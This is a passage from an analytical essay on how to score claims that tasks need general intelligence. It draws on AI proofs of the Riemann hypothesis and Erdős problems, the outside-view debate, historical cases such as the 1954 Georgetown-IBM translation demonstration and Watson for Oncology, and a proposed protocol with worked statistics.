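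Their result doesn't contradict Binder's, because the problems and conditions were different. Bloom selected these 68 for interest and difficulty from problems still open in August 2026, when AI systems had already solved several of Erdős's problems. The easiest ones were therefore already gone, much as the false claims dropped out of the invented hundred. The systems also worked alone on a small budget, whereas some of the results Binder counted came from unreleased models, expert mathematicians or very expensive runs. A forecaster asking whether AI will solve a famous conjecture by any means should start from Binder's figure, but one asking what a commercially available model can do unaided for a few hundred dollars should start much lower.

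### A problem that people had singled out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks the Riemann hypothesis deserves more weight than the other results. In an argument quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says it was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. After the earlier successes alone, he wrote, one could reasonably ask whether AI was "selectively picking off" famous problems that happened to be easier for it.

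Solving a famous problem is stronger evidence of AI's ability if someone named the problem beforehand. Whether AI can solve 5 percent of a hundred famous problems or 32 percent, it will almost certainly solve at least one, so learning that it has solved some famous problem hardly helps to distinguish the two cases. A particular problem picked beforehand has a 5 percent chance of being solved in the first case and a 32 percent chance in the second. Solving it is useful evidence because that result is more than six times as likely in the second case.

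The advantage shrinks if naming a problem attracts effort to it, as may happen with any famous claim. The proof would then still be strong evidence of what AI can do when people try hard, but weaker evidence of how soon AI will be able to do everything else.

Calling a result a warning sign is also a weaker claim than calling the problem AI-complete. Someone could have feared a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis because its methods would be useful for other things, without believing that a proof required general intelligence. Yudkowsky, as Mowshowitz quotes him, names nobody who made the stronger claim and gives no date more exact than "the last three decades", so his remark cannot supply step 1 of the seven-step inference.

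### How to score the Riemann hypothesis

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, but argued that people were misreading it. He wrote that current AI could not have found the proof on its own and that Alpöge had guided the work extensively over months. He reasoned that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician. He also stressed the specialised tools involved, Lean and its library mathlib, in which at least hundreds of people have written over two million lines of formal mathematics. The proof reminded him of Deep Blue's victory, a special-purpose achievement that did not generalise to much else.

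Alpöge's account supports part of this. He writes that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So both contributed a great deal, but only an attempt without him could show whether Claude needed him. Even if it did, that would not rule out human-level general intelligence, since mathematicians need collaborators too.

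One claim is that no machine without general intelligence can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Its status depends on who did the work and on what kind of system Claude is.

| View of the proof | State of the claim |
|---|---|
| Claude did the essential work and is narrow | Refuted |
| Claude did the essential work and is general | Fallen only to a general model, as the claim would lead one to expect |
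| Alpöge and Claude needed each other | Unresolved |

Marcus's two arguments put the claim in different rows. If the proof required Alpöge, no machine has yet done the task, and the claim still stands. If the proof resembles Deep Blue's victory, a narrow system did the task, and the claim is false. A scorer who agrees with Marcus that AGI has not arrived would still have to choose between these verdicts.

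The comparison with Deep Blue is also weaker than it looks, because Deep Blue could not answer even simple questions about chess, whereas Claude can discuss its proofs, write software and translate. Marcus's point about the tools is stronger, since Lean and mathlib are of little use outside mathematics and programming, but a general intelligence can use specialised tools too.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. That prediction is closest to the second row. But he compares the result to uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade and worrying mainly because of what the same process could produce next. Someone could accept that comparison and still deny that Claude is general today, in which case the claim would be refuted.

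### What forecasters expected

Few people expected a proof in 2026. In October, after OpenAI released a weaker result known as quasi-Riemann, Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought even this was "complete science fiction". As recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the full hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them do not update their forecasts regularly, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates, though nowhere near 2026.

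The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on LEAP, its monthly forecasting panel, whether AI would substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040. They gave it a 60 percent chance. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

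The event came about fourteen years before the deadline. Because of early-resolution bias, the outcome alone cannot show that 60 percent was too low. The date is stronger evidence, since a 60 percent chance spread evenly over fifteen years is only about 6 percent a year. AI has since helped to solve two of the seven problems, if Navier–Stokes is included, which Binder lists as solved.

Within a week of the Riemann proof, according to Mowshowitz, the chance on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. That problem, another of the seven, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5 percent had been too low.

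The new price happens to match a simple base rate. If the remaining problems in Binder's top 100 are solved as quickly as others have been since May, each has about a 55 percent chance of being solved by the end of 2027. But P versus NP was not solved in those six months, and the problems that remain are probably harder than those that were solved. Better models could make up for this, as they did in 2026. The base rate is a reasonable starting point, and traders would need to know how much effort had already gone into P versus NP to improve on it.

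### Tasks with and without a reliable check

Marcus and Yudkowsky draw opposite lessons from the proof, but both connect it to the ability to test answers. Lean quickly checks whether each attempt succeeded, much as the result of a game does for a chess program. Marcus points out that medicine, business and robotics have no comparable test, and says he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other fields. Yudkowsky is concerned about the tasks that do have such a test.

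Their disagreement is therefore partly about where particular tasks belong. AI research is hard to place. A researcher can measure whether a change to a training method lowers a model's error rate, and a system could try thousands of changes. But there is no automatic test for which question is worth studying, or for whether a better score reflects the ability people care about.

Mathematics has the same division. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof for human readers, with help from AI models. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove, although the computer checks had finished the day before. A claim that no narrow system can find a proof is much easier to score than a claim that none can make mathematicians understand it, and DeMillo and Lipton care about understanding.

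Binder's figures are thus most useful for claims about tasks with an exact goal and an easy, reliable check. In the bet between Marcus and Brundage, converting proofs into a form that a computer can check is such a task, and writing bug-free programs comes fairly close. The judges will have to rely on their own taste for the novels and screenplays, so how a hundred conjectures turned out is little help in predicting their verdict.

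## What would a fair reference class of predictions about generality look like?

Suppose someone claims today that no narrow system can write a novel good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Like Hofstadter's speculation about chess, this claim belongs to several groups at once: claims about writing, claims about work that people do entirely on a computer, claims about tasks that can't be checked automatically, and claims from the 2020s. The claim itself doesn't determine which group's failure rate to use.

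### One claim, many base rates

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) explains that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. Hájek argues that this is a difficulty for versions of all the main theories of probability, including the theory that probability is a person's degree of belief, although many philosophers treat it as a difficulty only for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency within a class. He proposes to treat conditional probability as basic. A claim would then have one probability of failing given that it is about writing and another given that it dates from the 2020s, but no unconditional probability of failing. This removes the question of which probability is the true one, but Hájek concedes that it leaves open which one to act on.

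The more closely a reference class matches the new case, the fewer members it usually has, which makes its refutation rate hard to estimate. In an invented example, a researcher has scored a large collection of old claims. Narrow systems have refuted 24 of the 40 claims about work done entirely on a computer (60 percent) and 12 of the 60 claims about tasks with no automatic check (20 percent). Claims in both groups would be the best comparison for the novel. But if the collection has only three of those, one of them refuted, the share is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 91 percent.

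A bigger collection of claims would help, up to a point. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, an article in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. With thousands of scored claims, a forecaster could compare a method's forecasts with the results in every group and correct them wherever they ran high or low, but nobody has scored that many AI-completeness claims.

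### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo used the name "outside view" for a forecast that relies on what happened in similar cases and ignores the details of the case at hand, whereas an inside view starts from those details. Kahneman's example was his own team, which expected to write a school curriculum in about two years but took eight. One member had recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams never finished and that the rest took seven to ten years.

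Forecasters have argued for two decades about whether this advice applies to AI. In October 2005 Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested collecting cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it, then checking what fraction of the events happened and how long they took. In an earlier message with the same title, he had suggested adding other features of each prediction and running a regression. A count of AI-completeness claims would closely resemble this proposal, because it also groups predictions by what people said.

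Yudkowsky objected that when Hanson chose his reference class, he already had a good idea of what it would show. He asked why Hanson hadn't used all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought outside views were for cases where one can look up what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing. Hanson agreed that leaving out cases because of their effect on the result would bias it, but he considered inside views so unreliable that even a crude count would usually be a big improvement.

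The argument resumed a few years later on LessWrong, this time over whether self-improving AI would suddenly transform the world. One commenter had grouped that belief with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put their success rate at zero. Hanson had classed the event itself with four earlier jumps in growth, the last two being farming and industry, and had inferred that the economy would next double every week or two. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) calls this "reference class tennis". He wrote that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design. All three had picked a class that gave the answer they already favoured.

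Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for homework because the next assignment resembles past ones as much as they resemble each other. In one study, students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they had with earlier essays. Where cases lack this similarity, he prefers to reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions. Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views differ only in degree. He advised people to compare the concepts they rely on, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", by how useful others had found them.

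Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed giving up the term "outside view". He had noticed people using it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and even distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, and he guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. He objected that people gave these other methods credibility because of the experiments on homework, which never tested them. He didn't object to reference classes themselves, but he wanted people to name the method they were using and, if it was a reference class, to say which one.

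For AI-completeness claims, a researcher can answer one part of Yudkowsky's objection, that people may pick a reference class for the answer it gives, by choosing the class before scoring any claims. It is harder to answer the other part, that the cases in a class may not be similar enough. Chess, draughts and Go plausibly belong in one class, but it is doubtful that foreign policy belongs with them. A researcher can partly address this by sorting the scored claims by kind of task and comparing their failure rates. If the rates hardly differ, the choice of class matters less.

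### Why both kinds of prediction belong in the class

A list of AI-completeness claims includes only predictions that a task would require general intelligence. Other people predicted that a special-purpose program would be enough for a task, and some of them were badly wrong about when one would succeed. A fair reference class has to include their predictions too.

An AI-completeness claim says that a task needs general intelligence, which contradicts the claim that a narrow system will be enough. If a narrow system does the task, the AI-completeness claim is wrong and the other is right. Without a deadline, the claim that a narrow system will be enough can be proved right but never wrong, so it is as lopsided as an AI-completeness claim. A scorer should record separately whether a narrow system did the task by the deadline and whether one has done it since.

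Collecting both kinds of prediction also lets a forecaster test whether the AI-completeness label helps predict which tasks narrow systems will do. In the hypothetical set of a hundred AI-completeness claims, narrow systems did 36 of the tasks within thirty years. If they also did 36 percent of the tasks that people had declared to be within their reach, the experts could not tell the two kinds of task apart, and the figure reflects only the general pace of automation. If they did 72 percent of those supposedly easier tasks, the label was informative even though more than a third of the sceptics' claims failed, because the tasks the sceptics picked were half as likely to be automated. A forecaster who counts only the sceptics' claims can't distinguish these cases, because 36 percent of the claims fail in both.

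### Machine translation, 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules, one of which handled word order. Russian reverses the two words for "major general", so the linguists attached the number 21 to one word and 110 to the other. When the program met a 110, it looked back for a 21 and swapped the words if it found one. Before the demonstration, officials in Washington who knew no Russian had produced correct translations by following the same kind of instructions by hand, so the procedure required no understanding of the text.

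Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that in "five, perhaps three" years machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He estimated that translating scientific and technical writing might take as many as a hundred rules. In the front-page *New York Times* article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store or the languages it could handle.

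The demonstration was a poor sample of the task. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, examined the program's dictionary and codes and found that many of them suited only the sentences shown. None of the sentences was negative, a question, or more than one clause long, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Georgetown got no official support for further work until June 1956. Its new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned that approach.

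Ten years later, the agencies that paid for such research had the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee review the field. ALPAC (1966) reported that the government had spent some $20 million in ten years and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The Air Force's machine translations, which people had to edit, cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. The committee also observed that the sentences from 1954 were more readable than recent output, but it was in effect comparing a selected sample with an unselected one. Hutchins considers the comparison invalid because the linguists had designed the early program around a small set of sentences.

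Dostert was right that a narrow system would be enough, but his date was wrong by decades. His wording leaves a little room for argument, since he said only that translation "may well be" a fact in "important functional areas", but no machine was doing useful translation of that kind in 1959. From 1977 a Canadian program, METEO, translated weather bulletins from English into French, and in the 2010s neural networks built only for translation made usable translations of ordinary text routine.

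ALPAC's report also contains the opposing claim, made in 1964 by Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, that adequate machine translation would come only once the machine could "understand" what it was translating. A judge will mark this as refuted only if they take "adequate" to mean useful, rather than as good as a skilled human translator, and think that translation networks understand nothing. Dostert and Yngve were talking about the same task, ten years apart, but a list of things that sceptics got wrong might well include Yngve and would leave out Dostert. Grady's archive of failed AI predictions is the reverse, because it collects only the errors of optimists.

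### Watson for Oncology

After Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM set out to sell versions of it to hospitals. Watson for Oncology, which IBM trained with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, suggested treatments for individual cancer patients. Anyone who sells a special-purpose product for a job implies that the job can be done without general intelligence. IBM implied this about choosing a treatment, though it did not argue it.

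The results were mixed at first and then poor. Doctors at Manipal hospital in Bengaluru reported in 2018 that the system's suggestions agreed with their own specialists in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. That July, the health news site STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that the product had given unsafe and incorrect recommendations and had learned largely from a small number of hypothetical patients. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent $62 million on a separate Watson tool for cancer, according to university auditors, and had shelved it without putting it into regular use. IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business in 2022.

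Watson for Oncology failed as a product, but the claim behind it is unresolved because IBM set no deadline for it. Scoring the claim would also require deciding what counts as success. Agreement with local specialists is a weak test, because a system could agree with them in 93 percent of cases and still be dangerous in the rest, or disagree with them and be right.

### Hinton and the radiologists

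The AI Forecast Ledger counts Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists as a miss, but the remark is harder to score than that suggests. In the fuller quotation in Inside Story, Hinton loosens his five-year deadline by adding that "It might be ten years". Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the task of diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew a great deal about the subject of the prediction, but whether to train radiologists also depends on matters outside his field.

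The advice looks poor in hindsight. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures that the AI Forecast Ledger cites, though two of those years came before Hinton spoke. A Learning Day's *AI isn’t replacing radiologists* (2025), citing an article by the researcher Deena Mousa, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025 and that radiologists' average income is $520,000. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives a higher salary figure of $571,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology jobs will grow 5 percent in the decade to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all jobs, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, which attributes the demand to an ageing population and more use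 of imaging.

None of these figures measures how well machines read scans. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. CheXNet arrived about a year after Hinton's remark, but it was a narrow system. Its pneumonia result covers one condition and one kind of image, so that result alone cannot show that machines read scans in general better than radiologists do.

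A careful scorer would therefore record three results. A narrow system detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than radiologists in 2017. Whether deep learning beat radiologists across their whole range of scans by 2021, or by 2026, can't be scored without comparisons on many conditions and kinds of scan. Machines did not replace radiologists by either date. The AI Forecast Ledger scored the last of these, because it asked whether AI had displaced radiologists. Employment figures don't settle whether reading scans needs general intelligence, because a narrow system could do it while every radiologist kept their job.

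### Four candidate classes

Counting both kinds of prediction still leaves open where to find them. There are at least four places to look.

| Candidate class | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every use of "AI-complete" in a fixed body of papers before a set year | Ordinary claims that nobody quotes, with names, dates and exact wording | Claims in other words, such as Hofstadter's; anything before the 1980s |
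| Survey milestones | Fairly precise tasks, with forecasts from hundreds of people | Whether the respondents thought a task needed general intelligence |
| Complete lists by single authors | Everything one person predicted, including the dull entries | Other people's judgement; most lists have only about ten entries |
| Paired claims that general intelligence is and is not needed | Both sides of a dispute about one task | Tasks that nobody argued about; pairs are rare |

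Searching for "AI-complete" comes closest to a true sampling frame. A researcher could collect every sentence containing the term from papers at the main AI and computational linguistics conferences up to 2010. Many of these sentences would be unusable because some authors only mention the idea, some use the term to mean "very hard", and some use it to excuse themselves from a larger problem. Authors also repeat one another, so a hundred papers may contain only one distinct claim about natural language.

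There is no well-known published audit of this kind. Levermore, Luu and Armstrong scored other sorts of prediction. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) provides a useful model for the method, but it audits benchmark results and similar measurements. The shortage extends well beyond AI-completeness claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check forecasters' calibration.

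Survey milestones have the best records, and their main gap would be easy to close in future surveys. For each task, the organisers could also ask how likely it is that a narrow system will be the first to do it.

Including every prediction from a single author's list avoids selection among those predictions, but the list itself may have been selected because one of them became well known. People still read Hofstadter's ten speculations largely because of the one about chess. The predictions on a list may also rest on the same theory of mind, in which case they could all be wrong for the same reason.

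Pairs of opposing claims about the same task are the most informative per case, because they show whether either side could tell which tasks a narrow system could do. Such pairs exist only where informed people disagreed, so the results may not apply to tasks on which nearly everyone agrees. Dostert and Yngve made one such pair of claims about translation. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is not another, because both accept that success on eight of its tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

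The most practical approach is probably to search a fixed body of papers both for claims that a task is AI-complete and for claims that a narrow system would be enough for the same task.

### A protocol

The steps below would produce such a class. Each guards against a distortion that affects existing lists.

1. Choose the sampling frame. Name the journals and conferences, the search terms for both kinds of claim, and the rule for drawing a random sample if there are too many results. The AI Forecast Ledger says that it logs the "loudest" predictions, which is a rule that nobody else could apply and get the same list.
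2. Set two dates, one after which no new claim can enter and one on which the outcomes count. Costa froze all the evidence at 12 August 2026 and listed four known AI systems that the sample had left out, so that nobody would take it for a complete catalogue.
3. Apply a wording rule. Copy each sentence exactly, with its date. Keep it only if it asserts that a task does or does not need general intelligence, and leave out sentences that say only that the task is hard. Enter a revised claim as a new one.
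4. Write the resolution criteria before looking up any results. This is difficult in 2026, when everyone has some idea of what AI can do. Where possible, use a test that the claimant named or that researchers were using at the time.
5. Give the claims to at least two judges who do not know who made them. Famous sentences need paraphrasing first, because a judge who recognises Hofstadter will also remember Deep Blue.
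6. Record falls to narrow systems and falls to general systems separately, with dates, and keep watching a task after a general system has done it.
7. Keep every unresolved claim, with the date on which somebody last checked it and a rough note of how much work people have put into the task.
8. Group the falls by shared cause, such as one model or one training method, and report an effective sample size.
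9. Keep the vague claims and report worst-case bounds.

For step 6, the researchers need to define generality in advance. They might call a system general if, without redesign, it also does at least 15 of 20 unrelated tasks from a published list. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, so they should repeat the count with a stricter one and a looser one. A definition will not end every dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that differing definitions of AGI explain part of the disagreement among forecasters, but that people who share definitions and information still reach very different conclusions.

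Step 8 matters for the sources of evidence too. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 came from a single programme, run by METR. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the sources' shares:

H = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of the results that source i supplied. Here H is 0.542, and 1/H is 1.85. Sixteen sources had contributed, but the record was about as concentrated as one with fewer than two equal sources. If most verdicts on AI-completeness claims depended on one company's announcements, the same calculation would expose it.

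### Twenty invented claims

Suppose researchers follow the protocol and draw 20 AI-completeness claims. Narrow systems have done the tasks in 8 of them, and only general models have done the tasks in another 3. Of the rest, 5 are unresolved and 4 are unscorable. The failure rate varies widely depending on the rule used to calculate it.

| What is counted | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen tasks among settled claims | 11 of 11 | 100% |
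| Refuted claims among settled claims | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Refuted claims among scorable claims | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Refuted claims among all claims, lowest case | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Refuted claims among all claims, highest case | 17 of 20 | 85% |

The 100 percent figure is uninformative because a claim counts as settled here only if AI has solved its task. The 73 percent figure separates narrow systems from general ones but still leaves out unresolved claims. The 50 percent figure includes them, counting them as claims that narrow systems have not refuted so far.

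The bounds of 40 and 85 percent depend on the 5 unresolved and 4 vague claims. The lower bound assumes that narrow systems never do any of the unresolved tasks and that none of the vague claims is false, which leaves only the 8 claims already refuted. The upper bound assumes that all 9 are false, for a total of 17. Both bounds assume that the 3 claims whose tasks only general models have done are true. If narrow systems might do those tasks later, the upper bound is 100 percent. The range for claims refuted by now is narrower, from 8 to 12 of the 20, or 40 to 60 percent.

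The figures also depend on what counts as general. If the judges reclassified the models behind the 3 general falls as narrow, 11 claims would be refuted. The refuted share would rise from 73 to 100 percent of settled claims and from 50 to 69 percent of scorable claims, and the bounds would become 55 and 100 percent.

Two judges will not always agree. If they give the same verdict on 16 of the 20 claims, their raw agreement is 80 percent, but some of that is luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction:

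κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect from two judges who handed out verdicts at random in the same proportions. If both judges use the four verdicts 8, 3, 5 and 4 times, pₑ is (8² + 3² + 5² + 4²)/20², or 0.285, and κ is 0.72. That is respectable, but the 4 disputed claims could still move the refuted share among all claims by up to 20 percentage points.

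For a precise new claim of the same kind, the natural starting estimate is a 50 percent chance of refutation, provided that the forecast covers about as much time as has passed since the old claims were made. This estimate is very uncertain. With 8 of 16 claims refuted, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 75 percent, even if all the outcomes are independent. To narrow that to 10 points either side, the researchers would need about 96 independent scorable claims, or about 120 in total if a fifth are again too vague to score. They would need more if the outcomes share causes.

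Comparing the sceptics' tasks with tasks that other people said narrow systems could do also requires a large number of tasks in each group. If narrow systems had done 12 of 16 tasks in the second group, the gap in success rates would be 25 percentage points. That would suggest that the sceptics had picked harder tasks, but chance could easily produce such a gap in groups this small.

### Has AI changed too much for any class to help?

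The most serious objection to building a reference class is that AI has changed too much for any class of past claims to be informative. Nearly all the claims that a researcher could score date from a time when engineers had to design a separate program for each task. Now a single model does thousands of tasks, and the rate at which famous mathematics problems are solved has risen almost sixtyfold within a year. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the general point with the example of a 100-megaton bomb. The history of economic transitions would help forecast the years after the blast only if there were already reason to think that an economy would survive it. On this view, students' planning errors are a reason to correct for a known bias and nothing more.

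Forecasters can accept this objection, but if they think the past is uninformative, they can cite neither the tasks that sceptics were wrong about nor the seventy years of broken promises. They have to argue from mechanisms instead of counts, by explaining what it is about a task that would let a narrow system do it or prevent one from doing it. Roitblat's point about well-structured problems is an argument of this kind, and so is the argument that AI advances fastest where a machine can check the answers. Applied to the Pulitzer novel, these arguments favour the person who says that no narrow system will write one, because although there is plenty of text to learn from, there is no quick test for a great book.

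Arguments from mechanisms can also go wrong, and their errors are harder to notice. Yngve's argument that translation needs understanding was about a mechanism, and it sounded convincing in 1964. In *Vet Abstractions*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's main criticism of AI risk discussions is that people trust concepts nobody has vetted. He recommends looking for examples and testing whether the concepts fit them.

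A fair list of scored claims would supply those examples, even for someone who rejects its base rate. Suppose that 10 of the 16 scorable claims in the invented sample concern tasks with an automatic check and 6 concern tasks without one, and that narrow systems have done 7 of the tasks with a check and 1 of those without. That would fit the argument about checking, but if checks made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 12 percent of the time. With a larger sample, the researchers could repeat the comparison using only tasks solved after 2020. If the gap had vanished, the argument about checking would be out of date too.
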